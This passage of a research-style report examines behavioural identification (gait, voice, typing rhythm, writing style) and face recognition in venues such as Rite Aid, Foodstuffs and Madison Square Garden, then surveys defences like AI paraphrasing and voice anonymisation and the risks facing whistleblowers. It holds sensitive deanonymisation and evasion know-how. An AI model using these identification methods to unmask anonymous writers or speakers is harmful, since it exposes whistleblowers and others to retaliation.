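If both rates held, a shortlist of 20 followed by a voice comparison would give the right name about 73% of the time (0.78 × 0.93). When the shortlist lacked the author, the comparison would rarely return a name. The same voice system found 66% of speakers when it searched 6,000 people directly, so the gain in accuracy is modest. The investigator saves much more in effort, needing recordings of 20 people instead of thousands and being able to look for them by name. The text stage alone would not be enough, because it rarely ranked the right journalist first.

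This is still adding LLRs. The text comparison raises the odds for the people it shortlists, and the voice comparison multiplies those odds again. But the voice comparison can't recover an author whom the text comparison left out, so a 20-name shortlist can lead to the right author at most 78% of the time. A longer list raises that limit but gives the voice comparison more strangers to mistake for the author. People who write similarly may also share a region and a profession, which makes their accents more alike than those of random strangers.

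Both methods need reference data tied to the same person. A BRIAR gallery stores each volunteer's photographs and walking videos under one identity. An investigator who narrows in steps has to link the data by name, and a talk by a different David Chen would not help confirm a match. The unknown samples must also come from one person. If the podcast guest was only speaking for the blogger, even a perfect voice match would identify the wrong person.

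### All four signals together

A search of research preprints found no study that combines gait, voice, typing rhythm and writing style, though one may exist elsewhere. Studies of two signals are small. A survey, *Sensor-based Continuous Authentication of Smartphones' Users Using Behavioral Biometrics* (2020), cites a test of gait and voice with 31 people. Error rates were 2.8–43% for voice alone, 14–17% for gait alone and 2–12% for the two together. According to *Fast computation of the performance evaluation of biometric systems* (2012), only one known study had combined typing with another kind of biometric. That study used voice and had ten participants. CSIAC, the US defence information centre, asks how far data on walking, typing and voice could help locate a person, but reports no result. The 0.5% error rate for four signals is therefore only a calculation, with no measurement to compare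 it with.

A proper test would have to record all four signals from the same people. Pairing the walkers in one dataset with the typists in another would be easier, but it would make the signals independent by construction, and whether they are independent is the main question. The volunteers would also have to compose their own text. The Aalto typing recordings wouldn't work because everyone copied set sentences, which reveal nothing about their own writing style.

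The reference data and the test samples should come from sessions weeks apart, with different clothes, keyboards, microphones and topics, since webcam motion and typing rhythm both did much worse across sessions. Some of the people searched for should be missing from the reference data. Showing with 95% confidence that false matches are rarer than one in a million takes about three million error-free comparisons between different people, which requires at least 2,450 volunteers. Researchers would also need to report results for each pair and trio of signals, because few people leave all four in one place.

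An employer may have reference data for all four signals, but it can combine them only if the unknown person also left all four, and a leaked memo contains only writing.

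## What casinos, shops and other venues use

Most venues that identify visitors use face recognition. Casinos, supermarkets and arenas already have cameras at the doors, and a photograph of someone's face is easier to get than a labelled recording of their walk. These systems show how often staff act on wrong matches outside the laboratory, although a face is not a behavioural signal, and the same cameras also film how people walk. The clearest commercial and police uses of behavioural signals are typing checks by banks, voice checks in call centres and gait searches of police video in China.

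### Casinos

Casinos look for people they have banned and people they want to look after. Vixio's *Big Brother Hovers Over Casinos With Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) quotes the NIST scientist Patrick Grother as saying that many Las Vegas casinos already used face recognition to spot high-rollers and card sharks among visitors they mostly don't know. His remarks appear to date from a December 2021 conference, so the practice is several years old.

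Newer products connect the camera to the customer's account. Konami, a gambling machine maker, sells casinos the SYNKROS management system and a face log-in for it, SYNK Vision. According to Biometric Update's *Konami and Xailient partner on edge facial recognition for gambling machines*, Konami licensed the log-in to Australian operators in early 2023, then announced a partnership with Xailient, whose face matching runs on a device near the camera instead of a distant server. The companies' stated aims include log-ins without a card, bonuses, checks for money laundering and "anonymous player tracking". The last presumably means following a player who has no account, in which case the record would get a name as soon as the player opened one.

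In 2026 Xailient announced that Gaming Laboratories International, an independent laboratory that tests gambling equipment, had validated its casino product. Biometric Update's *Xailient's facial recognition technology for casinos gets GLI validation* lists the functions the laboratory reviewed, including recognising patrons, enrolling them automatically and exchanging data with a casino's management system. The article gives no error rate and names no casino that has installed the product. The validation is evidence that the product works as Xailient describes, but it doesn't establish how often the product identifies the wrong person.

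When a visitor logs in without a card, the software has to compare them with every member, so even a low error rate can produce false matches. Suppose a casino has 100,000 members and its software has a false match rate of one in a million. A visitor who isn't a member would have about a 10% chance of matching at least one account. The same article also describes patrons who forget their card, borrow someone else's or avoid enrolling as gaps that face recognition can close. Leaving the card at home was a way for patrons to gamble without adding to a named record.

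Other software tracks how customers gamble. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that casino operators in Macau had begun combining cameras, face recognition and electronically tagged chips to estimate which customers were likely to lose the most. The operators used this behavioural data to value customers, not to identify them.

None of these accounts mentions gait recognition. Casinos have reasons to keep their security methods private, so some may use it without saying so.

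### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged in court that the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and that staff put at least tens of thousands of people on its watchlist, often using blurry security footage or phone photos. Rite Aid settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

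When the software found a match, it sent both photos to an employee's phone with an instruction, but generally without the match score. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

Rite Aid kept few records of how alerts turned out, yet employees logged thousands of false ones between December 2019 and July 2020. In the same months, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person, which suggests many of these were false too. One photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days. Another, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them around Los Angeles, according to an FTC guide for businesses. That was nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in the period, implying a total of more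 than 20,000. These photos resemble the "hub" voices that turn up near the top of many unrelated searches.

The size of Rite Aid's list made false matches more common. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a list of 300 people would wrongly flag about 3 shoppers in 10,000. A list of 30,000 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100, or 30 people a day in a store with 1,000 daily visitors. Rite Aid's false match rate is unknown because it never tested the software or asked its first vendor for test results. That vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

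The errors probably did not affect all racial groups equally. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low scores. In one case, staff called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a photo that employees described as showing a blonde white woman.

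Under the settlement, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them.

### Foodstuffs

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, has published much better figures, partly because the country's Privacy Commissioner monitored its trial. From February to September 2024, cameras in 25 supermarkets compared everyone who entered with a list of people that store had recorded as offenders. The first three figures in the table come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, and the others come from the company's summary of the evaluation, *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*.

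| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of one person | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts that staff confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| People approached | about 870 |
| Wrong person approached | 9 |
| Wrong person asked to leave | 2 |

Staff did not confirm 534 alerts. That is one for every 423,000 scans but 31% of all alerts, because very few shoppers are on a supermarket's list. Two trained employees had to check each match before anyone acted on it, which evidently kept most of the doubtful alerts from leading to confrontations.

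Foodstuffs said its facial recognition had been right more than 98% of the time, counting all 1,742 alerts. But staff could discover a mistake only by approaching someone, and there were nine mistakes in about 870 approaches, or roughly one in 97. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* had raised the same objection to earlier figures, when the company reported one clear misidentification and Consumer NZ counted five.

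The true number may be higher because the stores kept poor records. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, Sagen points out that the regulator's full report includes up to 13 failures of the checking process and 104 more cases with incomplete notes. In 31 of those, staff certainly approached the person but did not record whether the match was right. If all 117 were wrong approaches, the error rate would be about 13%. Most were probably just careless notes, but nobody can now check.

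The company's evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti, estimated that the system had reduced serious harm, such as assaults and abuse, by 16%, or about 100 incidents. It attributed half of this to staff stepping in early and half to offenders staying away. If so, the 25 stores would otherwise have had over 600 serious incidents. Consumer NZ noted that all 320 of the group's stores had reported only 130 cases of assault or abuse in an earlier six-month period, so the evaluator must have been counting much more than the published statistics did. The comparison was also weaker than planned because, Sagen reports, stores without the system gradually stopped supplying good data. This left the evaluator comparing outcomes over time without random assignment. A reduction is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

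New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner found the supermarket facial recognition trial lawful and effective, with caveats. The summary of its *FRT Inquiry* (2025) notes that the software came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population, so the office could not rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people. One of the people wrongly removed was a Māori woman in Rotorua, whom staff ordered out even though she showed identification. She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

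Foodstuffs has kept the system. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the evaluator's newer estimates, a 13% reduction in serious incidents and 369 avoided by July 2026. The company has also raised the match threshold from 90% to 93%. The threshold is a cut-off on the software's own score, though the company calls it an "accuracy level", so an alert at 93% doesn't have a 93% chance of being right.

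Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, reported 531 confirmed matches and no false positives in three Christchurch stores between October 2025 and January 2026. At the North Island rate, its software would have produced about 235 unconfirmed alerts. Either the South Island system was far more accurate or the company did not count alerts that staff dismissed.

### Bunnings

The Australian hardware chain Bunnings used a much shorter watchlist than Rite Aid. Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* reports that the list had a few hundred people on it, with images from the chain's own cameras and from state police. Between 2018 and 2021, the system scanned customers entering 63 stores. If a customer didn't match anyone on the list, the system deleted their data after about four milliseconds on average, according to KWM's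 *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that Bunnings had broken privacy law, partly by collecting face data without consent. In early 2026 a tribunal overturned that part of the ruling. It accepted that Bunnings could reasonably believe facial recognition was necessary, given repeated theft and violence in its stores and the number of potential weapons on the shelves. But it still found that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the system or carried out a formal risk assessment.

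KWM reports that the tribunal based its view that the system worked partly on the many matches and alerts it had generated. That is weak evidence on its own, since Rite Aid's system also generated many. The tribunal also had other evidence, including staff accounts of less theft and human checks for false positives. The Commissioner called the decision "a useful case study, rather than a green light" in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. Bunnings has begun installing face recognition in New Zealand. Biometric Update's *Bunnings introducing facial recognition to 42 New Zealand stores* reports that it planned to start with two Hamilton stores in April 2026.

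### Wrongly accused shoppers in Britain

Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, had facial recognition in 200 stores by December 2026, according to *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how three staff at a London branch confronted a customer, Warren Rajah, took his shopping and told him to leave after the system raised an alert about somebody else. Rajah had to send his passport and a photo to Facewatch, the supplier, to establish that he was not on its list.

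In April 2025, staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Security footage showed that he had bought one packet of cat treats and paid for it. Facewatch blamed human error in both cases.

Facewatch may be right, but shoppers can still be wrongly accused. Rajah's face had matched nothing, and Long's may well have matched correctly, because the mistake was the original accusation against him. Neither error would count as a false match in a laboratory test, and both could have happened with a perfect face recognition system. Published error rates therefore leave out the risk that a shopper is wrongly put on the list and the risk that staff approach the wrong customer.

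### Madison Square Garden

Shops say they are looking for offenders, but in June 2022 the company that owns Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, banned lawyers from all its venues while their firms were suing it. *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and Entertainment Venues* (Malone, 2025) describes how the company enforced the ban with software that could recognise hundreds of lawyers from the portraits on their firms' websites.

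The ban covered everyone at a firm, whether or not they worked on the case. In November 2022 security staff removed a mother accompanying her daughter's Girl Scout group to a show at Radio City Music Hall, another of the company's venues. She had played no part in her firm's lawsuit, according to the complaint summarised in *Madison Square Garden Owner Facing Class Action*. In its defence, the company said it had twice warned one of the banned firms in writing, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Working Group on Facial Recognition Technology*.

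The Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (2023) reports that the policy led to lawsuits, an inquiry by the state attorney general and proposed laws, and that a state judge said it violated civil rights law. Senator Liz Krueger called the policy retaliation in a statement published by the New York State Senate.

In the reported cases, the software identified the right people. A more accurate system would have enforced the ban more thoroughly, so lower error rates don't protect people from an operator who wants to exclude its opponents. The lawyers had never enrolled in the system. The arena took its reference data from labelled photos that their firms had published to attract clients. Signed articles and recorded talks could be used the same way.

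### Gait in Chinese policing

The best-known commercial gait system comes from Watrix, a Chinese company. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using it. Watrix's chief executive claimed it was 94% accurate and could identify people from up to 50 metres away, even with their backs turned or their faces covered. At the time, the system worked on recorded video and needed about ten minutes to search an hour of footage.

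The 94% figure comes from the company and means little without details of the test. In the BRIAR tests, one newer gait system scored over 90% on the most lenient measure and under 25% on the strictest. The technology does suit searches of recorded video, because detectives can review a list of candidates before anyone acts on it.

### Voiceprints in call centres

Banks and government offices use voiceprints, which are stored speaker embeddings, to check that callers are who they claim to be. This is verification, so the system makes only one comparison per call, but it can still fail. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice, and in 2023 a Vice journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI clone of his voice. Neither test gives an error rate, but both show that a company's accuracy claim for ordinary callers doesn't cover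 someone trying to deceive the system.

Call centres can also compare callers with recordings of known fraudsters, which is an open-set search. Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls a day, ten of them from fraudsters on its list. With the accuracy Lin and colleagues measured for 600 enrolled voices, at a 1% false alarm rate, the centre would catch about eight of the ten fraudsters and flag about 100 innocent callers.

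Organisations store voiceprints under legal names, so anyone with such a database could search it for the speaker in an anonymous recording. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, collected millions of voiceprints by asking callers to repeat a set phrase. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that HMRC had not obtained valid consent, and HMRC deleted about five million of them.

### Adding behaviour to existing cameras

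A venue that holds identifying data can find new uses for it. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that Madison Square Garden was scanning visitors' faces for security, four years before the arena began to exclude lawyers. Stored data can also leak. *MSG Data Breach Lawsuit Could Test Liability for Sports Venues* (Romano, 2026) describes a class action that a visitor filed in June 2026 after a data breach at the arena's owner.

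Gait recognition would require little new equipment. Foodstuffs can run face recognition on footage from its ordinary security cameras, and gait software also works on ordinary video. Venues mainly lack a collection of gait recordings linked to names, which a shop could start by saving footage of each person it adds to its watchlist. A casino could build a much larger collection, because each log-in at a machine links an account to video of the person walking up to it. Supermarkets could do the same with loyalty cards at the till.

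Gait recognition would raise too many false alarms to be a good way of alerting staff at the door, though. Staff in the Foodstuffs trial had about one unconfirmed alert for every 423,000 face scans. The BRIAR gait result allowed one false alarm in every 100 searches for people who were not in the gallery, a rate over 4,000 times higher. The units differ, since the supermarkets scanned some people repeatedly, but even at ten scans per visit the gait rate would be several hundred times higher. A stricter gait threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more of the people sought.

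Gait recognition is better suited to tasks with few candidates, such as following someone staff have already picked out. It would also be more useful to a venue with a grievance against a small group, such as a few hundred lawyers, than to a supermarket, provided the venue had already filmed them walking.

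## Defences a person can use

People who write, speak or type under a pseudonym can change a sample before anyone else receives it. This gives them more control than the lawyers whom Madison Square Garden turned away, who could do little about the portraits on their firms' websites. Researchers have tested such defences most thoroughly for writing and voice. In both cases, a defence looks much stronger against an attacker who doesn't know about it than against one who adapts to it.

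### Disguising style by hand

In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt asked volunteers who were not professional writers to hide their style in a short passage. The software of the time did no better than random guessing at identifying them. When volunteers imitated another author, some of the software attributed the passage to that author up to 67% of the time. Machine translation gave little protection.

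That software counted words and grammatical features, which a person can change. Language models also use a text's subject and reasoning, as Vitalik Buterin learned when an AI helped someone find his disguised document. The volunteers had to keep up the disguise for only one passage, but a pseudonymous account may need it for years.

### Paraphrasing with AI

A writer can have a language model rewrite every post instead of having to keep up a disguise. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while preserving the meaning. Argon rewrote every text twice, and the researchers then tested whether Opus 5.5 and Argon could name the authors. The table shows the percentage they named correctly.

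| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered peer reviews | Both | about 41 | about 15 |
| Signed journal reviews | Both | 21–24 | about 15 |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7 | 31.4 |

Rewriting did little to hide well-known writers. For 34 stories, Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the author. It named the right author for 32 of the originals and, on average, 27.5 of the rewritten versions.

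Clues in the content survive paraphrasing because a rewritten story has the same plot and themes, and a rewritten paper has the same method and references. Stories and papers lost the least in the test. The volunteered reviews lost the most, perhaps because a reviewer writes about a subject that someone else chose. That can't be the whole explanation, since the journal reviews lost only about a third.

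The team did not run this test with Fable 5.2, its strongest model at naming authors, so paraphrasing may protect people less than these figures suggest. Deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models, which have already been trained on them. Writers can estimate their risk by asking a model to rate how familiar it is with their name or username, since that rating predicted fairly well whom the model could identify. A low rating doesn't guarantee that the model can't identify them, and the next model may have more information about them.

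### Rewriting guided by a style profile

A language model hides an author's style better when its instructions are more specific. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a small language model read five texts by an author and describe the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote other texts by that author to suppress those habits. Zhang and Zhang took their own attack agent's reasons for naming a reporter as an article's author and turned them into instructions for rewriting the article.

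Both teams compared this with a plain paraphrase. In the table, lower F1 scores mean better privacy. Similarity compares the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, and 1 means no change in meaning.

| Test | Original | Plain paraphrase | Guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bloggers, F1 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Ten bloggers, similarity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Nine Google reviewers, F1 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
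| Nine Google reviewers, similarity | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| News articles, one suspected reporter, F1 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| News articles, right reporter in the agent's top three | 15.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Guided rewriting protected privacy better in every test but lost more of the meaning. In an example from Khan and colleagues, "an interesting article on human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns", which changes the blogger's meaning. A different language model kept more of the meaning, with a similarity of 0.82, but F1 fell only to 0.49. Zhang and Zhang also checked similarity and describe the content as largely unchanged, but give no figure.

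Adding random noise to the model's choice of words can hide an author almost completely, but it ruins the text. At the strictest setting, F1 for the bloggers fell to 0.07, while perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, rose from 41 to 8,770. On the short Google reviews, suppressing only the author's habits of length lowered F1 to 0.19, a slightly better result than using the full profile.

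These results depend on what the attacker knows. Khan and colleagues' main attacker learned each author's style only from original texts. When they retrained it on rewritten reviews, its F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.35. Zhang and Zhang tested their rewriting against the agent that supplied the rewriting instructions, so another attacker might identify a writer by habits that agent missed.

An F1 of 0.26 among ten bloggers is still better than guessing, which would score roughly 0.10. A signal this weak would identify few people in a large pool from one post, but an attacker could combine evidence from many posts.

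Whoever runs the rewriting model sees the original draft. Khan and colleagues used a model with public weights and three billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so a writer can rewrite a draft without sending it to anyone.

### What ordinary AI editing hides

Many people use AI to polish their writing without meaning to disguise it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release. The polished texts were more alike, with the variance in writing complexity falling by 21–50% in most comparisons. This variance also fell in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT appeared.

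The team then tested how well software could infer personal traits from the text before and after editing. For gender, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.50. For political party it fell from 0.66 to 0.59, against 0.49 for guessing, and for age group from 0.35 to 0.26, against 0.24. Editing removed most of the software's advantage over guessing for age, but left about 60% of it for gender and party. Editing also skewed the errors, making writers seem older, more often male and more often Democratic. An investigator who relied on such a profile could look for the wrong kind of person.

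Sourati and colleagues tested traits rather than authorship, and the three models they used are now old. The polished texts kept their meaning, so any mention of a job, a town or a former school would normally remain. Blending in also gives less protection on a forum where few other people use AI, because a polished post may stand out. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose written from a person's ideas 81% of the time. Readers who notice AI prose may also take an account less seriously.

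### Hiding the account from an AI provider

People who use a chatbot under their own name give its provider a record of what they write about and how they write. Anonymising proxies pass on requests without the user's name or internet address, but the provider still receives the text.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could link such requests to its existing customers. They used real conversations from 146 people who worked with coding agents and about 25,000 users of a general chatbot. They treated the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and searched the older ones for the closest embeddings.

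The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of people with no earlier record got at least one false match. At that setting, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the coding users who had an earlier record, and for up to about 10% of the general users. Guessing did so for at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the general users. The coding result comes from only about 30 people.

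If half the people using a proxy had an earlier record with the provider, at most 83–88% of the attack's matches would be correct for coding users, and at most half for general users. The provider could rely on a match for a coding user, but a match for a general user would be little more than a lead.

The team also tried using software to rewrite prompts in a formal style, using software to replace names and remove emoji and catchphrases, and adding text to mislead the embedding model about the topic. None of these substantially reduced the share of users linked. One conversation is enough to link someone, so a defence has to work every time. The team had already removed file paths and the names of users and repositories, but the subject of the prompts probably matters too, because a programmer tends to return to the same project.

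Using a proxy stops the provider from simply looking up the account. It works best for people who have never used that provider under their own name, since the provider has no earlier conversations to compare against. For others, a longer gap between the named and anonymous conversations makes them harder to link.

### Anonymising a voice

Voice anonymisation software replaces the speaker's voice but keeps the words. A typical system separates a recording into its words, its pitch and a speaker embedding, swaps the embedding for that of an artificial "pseudo-speaker", and synthesises new speech. Another kind transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the transcript.

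Research groups have compared voice anonymisation systems in the VoicePrivacy Challenge since 2020. The organisers try to recognise the speakers and report the equal error rate. A higher rate means better privacy, and 50% means that the recogniser does no better than chance. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports a rate of 3.3% for unprotected speech and above 50% for five of the systems when the attacker didn't know about the anonymisation. The rate fell for every system when the attacker anonymised the reference recordings with the same software.

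In the 2024 round, the attacker also retrained the recogniser on anonymised speech. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes 36 entries, and the table gives results for three of them as percentages. The last two columns show how many words a transcription program got wrong and how often software recognised the speaker's emotion. Guessing among four emotions would be right 25% of the time.

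| Speech | Equal error rate | Words wrong | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 1.9 | 71 |
| Voice conversion with emotion added back | 34.5 | 2.4 | 61 |
| Random mix of voice conversion and synthetic reading | 41.3 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Transcript read by a synthetic voice | 49.5 | 3.8 | 31 |

The synthetic reading hid the speaker almost completely because it kept only the words, but this also removed nearly all the emotion. Protection can also differ by gender. With one system, the error rate was 34% for women and 20% for men.

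The organisers then invited other researchers to attack seven of the systems. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* that the best attackers lowered the error rates by 7–18 percentage points, and conclude that the 2024 results overestimated privacy. The strongest systems still had error rates above 25%. The attackers did not test the synthetic reading on its own.

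An error rate of 25% protects a speaker well when there are many candidates. In a pool of 50 people that includes the speaker, a person flagged by the software would have about a 6% chance of being the speaker, compared with 30% for unprotected speech. But if investigators already think there is a 50% chance that a particular person made the recording, a match raises that chance to 75%.

The challenge also scores one utterance at a time, while a podcast contains hundreds. If errors were independent, combining the scores of four utterances would lower a 25% error rate to about 9%. Real errors are correlated, so the rate would fall less, but longer recordings should still be riskier than the published rates indicate.

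The attacks keep improving. According to *LiveAnon* (2026), a paper on software for anonymising live speech, the 2026 round uses a stronger attacker, trained on large amounts of converted speech, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2024. Someone who wants to hide their phrasing as well as their voice could have a model rewrite the transcript before a synthetic voice reads it.

### Hiding a typing rhythm

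The simplest defence against being identified by typing rhythm is to write the text offline and paste it. Writing it in an online editor doesn't work, because the editor's operator can time the keystrokes, and neither does using a work computer that logs every keystroke. Corrections typed after pasting still reveal a little of the person's rhythm, and these short samples could add up over many posts.

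Software can also delay each key press and release by a random amount, but this gives limited protection because the delays average out over many keystrokes. Ana and Ben, the invented typists in the earlier example, differ by more than 30 milliseconds in how long they hold a key. If software delays every press and every release by a random 0 to 100 milliseconds, the error in a single hold time has a standard deviation of about 41 milliseconds, enough to hide the difference. Over 50 keystrokes, the standard deviation of the error in the mean hold time falls to 41 / √50, or about 6 milliseconds, and Ana and Ben are easy to tell apart again.

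That is a calculation, not a test result. It suggests that random delays would help more against someone searching a large pool, where many typists differ by only a few milliseconds, than against an employer with two suspects. Longer delays would hide more but make the keyboard feel slow.

### Changing a walk

In the closest thing to a test of disguise, volunteers changed clothes in a laboratory, but they weren't trying to fool anyone. Newer gait systems handle clothing changes much better than older ones did. A pebble in the shoe or a faked limp might work, but the main gait datasets include no recordings of either, and the walker would have to keep it up in front of every camera.

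Someone can alter a video before publishing it to make their gait harder to recognise. *StablePrivacy* (2026) describes software that replaces a person's whole body with a generated one in the same poses. GaitBase, a standard gait recognition network, matched 24.7% of the original clips to the right person and 13.0% of the altered ones. Keeping the poses keeps the video useful but also preserves much of the walk. GaitBase was fairly weak even on the original clips and had not been trained on altered video, so a network trained on such video might identify more people.

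Other methods change the movement itself. A survey, *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021), cites one that lowered recognition from about 100% to 29%, 21% or 4%, depending on the recogniser. Ordinary blurring is a poor choice. In *GaitGuard* (2023), which tested filters for video from mixed-reality headsets, blurring reduced the accuracy of gait profiling by only 4.5%, compared with 40% for coarse pixels with added noise. None of these methods helps people filmed by someone else's camera. An interviewee who controls the filming can hide their gait by staying seated.

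### The defences compared

Each defence covers only one signal, so an anonymous podcast guest who uses software to change their voice could still be identified by their phrasing or the stories they tell.

| Signal | Defence | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Plain AI paraphrase | Some of the style | Subject, reasoning, personal details | Some meaning; whoever runs the model sees the draft |
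| Writing | Guided rewriting | More of the style | The same, plus traces that a retrained attacker can use | More meaning; samples of one's writing |
| Requests to a chatbot | Anonymising proxy | Account name and internet address | Subject and style of every request | Having to trust the proxy |
| Voice | Voice conversion | Much of the voice | Words, and enough of the voice to support a suspicion | Some emotion |
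| Voice | Synthetic reading of a transcript | Nearly all of the voice | Words | Most of the emotion |
| Typing | Composing offline and pasting | The rhythm on the website | Style, content, and any log on the computer itself | Very little |
| Typing | Random delays | Fine differences in timing | Averages over many keystrokes | A slower keyboard |
| Gait | Different clothes | Part of the body's outline | Movement and much of the build | A full change of clothes each time |
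| Gait | Altering the video | Half or more of the matches in tests | Movement, if the software keeps the poses | Video quality; needs control of the footage |

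## Anonymous whistleblowers and AI safety researchers

An anonymous workplace whistleblower has to hide from people who know them. The employer usually has a good idea of which staff could have known about the matter, which may narrow the candidates to a few dozen before anyone compares writing. It also has years of each person's emails and chat messages, which it can compare with the report, and logs of who opened, printed or forwarded which file.

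How much each of these helps depends on whether the whistleblower wrote the material. Passing on an internal memo that a colleague wrote reveals nothing of the whistleblower's own style, but writing an anonymous complaint provides a full sample of it.

| What the employer sees | What its records can show | What a style comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| An internal document, leaked word for word | Who opened, printed or sent it | Who wrote the document, often not the leaker |
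| A news article based on a source's account | Who had access to each fact in it | Little, unless it quotes the source at length |
| An anonymous report to the company's hotline | Who was present at the events | The writer's habits |
| An anonymous post on an outside forum | Whether anyone visited the forum on a work device | The writer's habits, though work emails are a different genre |
| An open letter with some names withheld | Little | The habits of whoever drafted it |

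### An inquiry among 50 people

In the earlier example of an unsigned post in a company of 50, the test had a 90% hit rate and a 1% false match rate, and 65% of its matches over many searches were correct. An employer runs only one inquiry, though, and it can end in four ways.

| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| The test flags only the author | 55% |
| It flags the author and at least one innocent colleague | 35% |
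| It flags only innocent colleagues | 4% |
| It flags nobody | 6% |

In nearly four inquiries out of ten, at least one innocent person comes under suspicion. If the test flags exactly one person, that person is the author about 95% of the time. This holds only if the author is one of the 50, and leaks also come from contractors, former staff and people using stolen passwords. If there is only a 50% chance that the author is one of the 50, a single flagged person is the author about 62% of the time.

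Real error rates may be much higher than 1%. At the 7.6% equal error rate of the best model in AuthBench, the test would flag nearly four innocent people on average, and only one flagged person in five would be the author.

Stylometry often matches texts because they share a topic rather than a style, so it is more likely to wrongly flag a colleague who has already raised the same concern openly in similar words. That colleague also has the most obvious motive. An investigator may count the match and the motive as separate evidence when both come from the person's concern about the issue.

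Readers made this kind of mistake in 2018, when the *New York Times* published an unsigned essay by a senior official in the Trump administration. Many noticed the word "lodestar", a favourite of Vice President Mike Pence, whose office denied that he had written the essay. Victoria Coates, a deputy national security adviser, was later rumoured to be the author and also denied it. She moved to the Department of Energy in February 2020 while the rumours were circulating. That October, Miles Taylor, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, announced that he had written the essay.

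An innocent suspect can offer little in their own defence, because no document shows that somebody did not write a post. The employer may stop trusting them with sensitive work without making an accusation they could answer. The real author then has to confess or let a colleague take the blame. A malicious author could also deliberately cast suspicion on a colleague by imitating their style.

### How investigators have found leakers

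In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to the news site The Intercept. A reporter for the site showed the government a copy to check that it was genuine. According to the FBI's affidavit, the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. An audit found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her desk computer. She admitted the leak when agents questioned her, and a court sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

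Outside experts noticed that the published scan also contained the faint yellow dots that many colour printers add to a page to encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The affidavit doesn't mention the dots, and the investigators didn't need them. They didn't need style analysis either, which would have pointed to the report's author.

Winner's confession removed the doubt left by the email, which was weak evidence by itself because she had only asked The Intercept about a podcast. An innocent colleague among the six who had written to The Intercept about the same podcast would have looked just as guilty.

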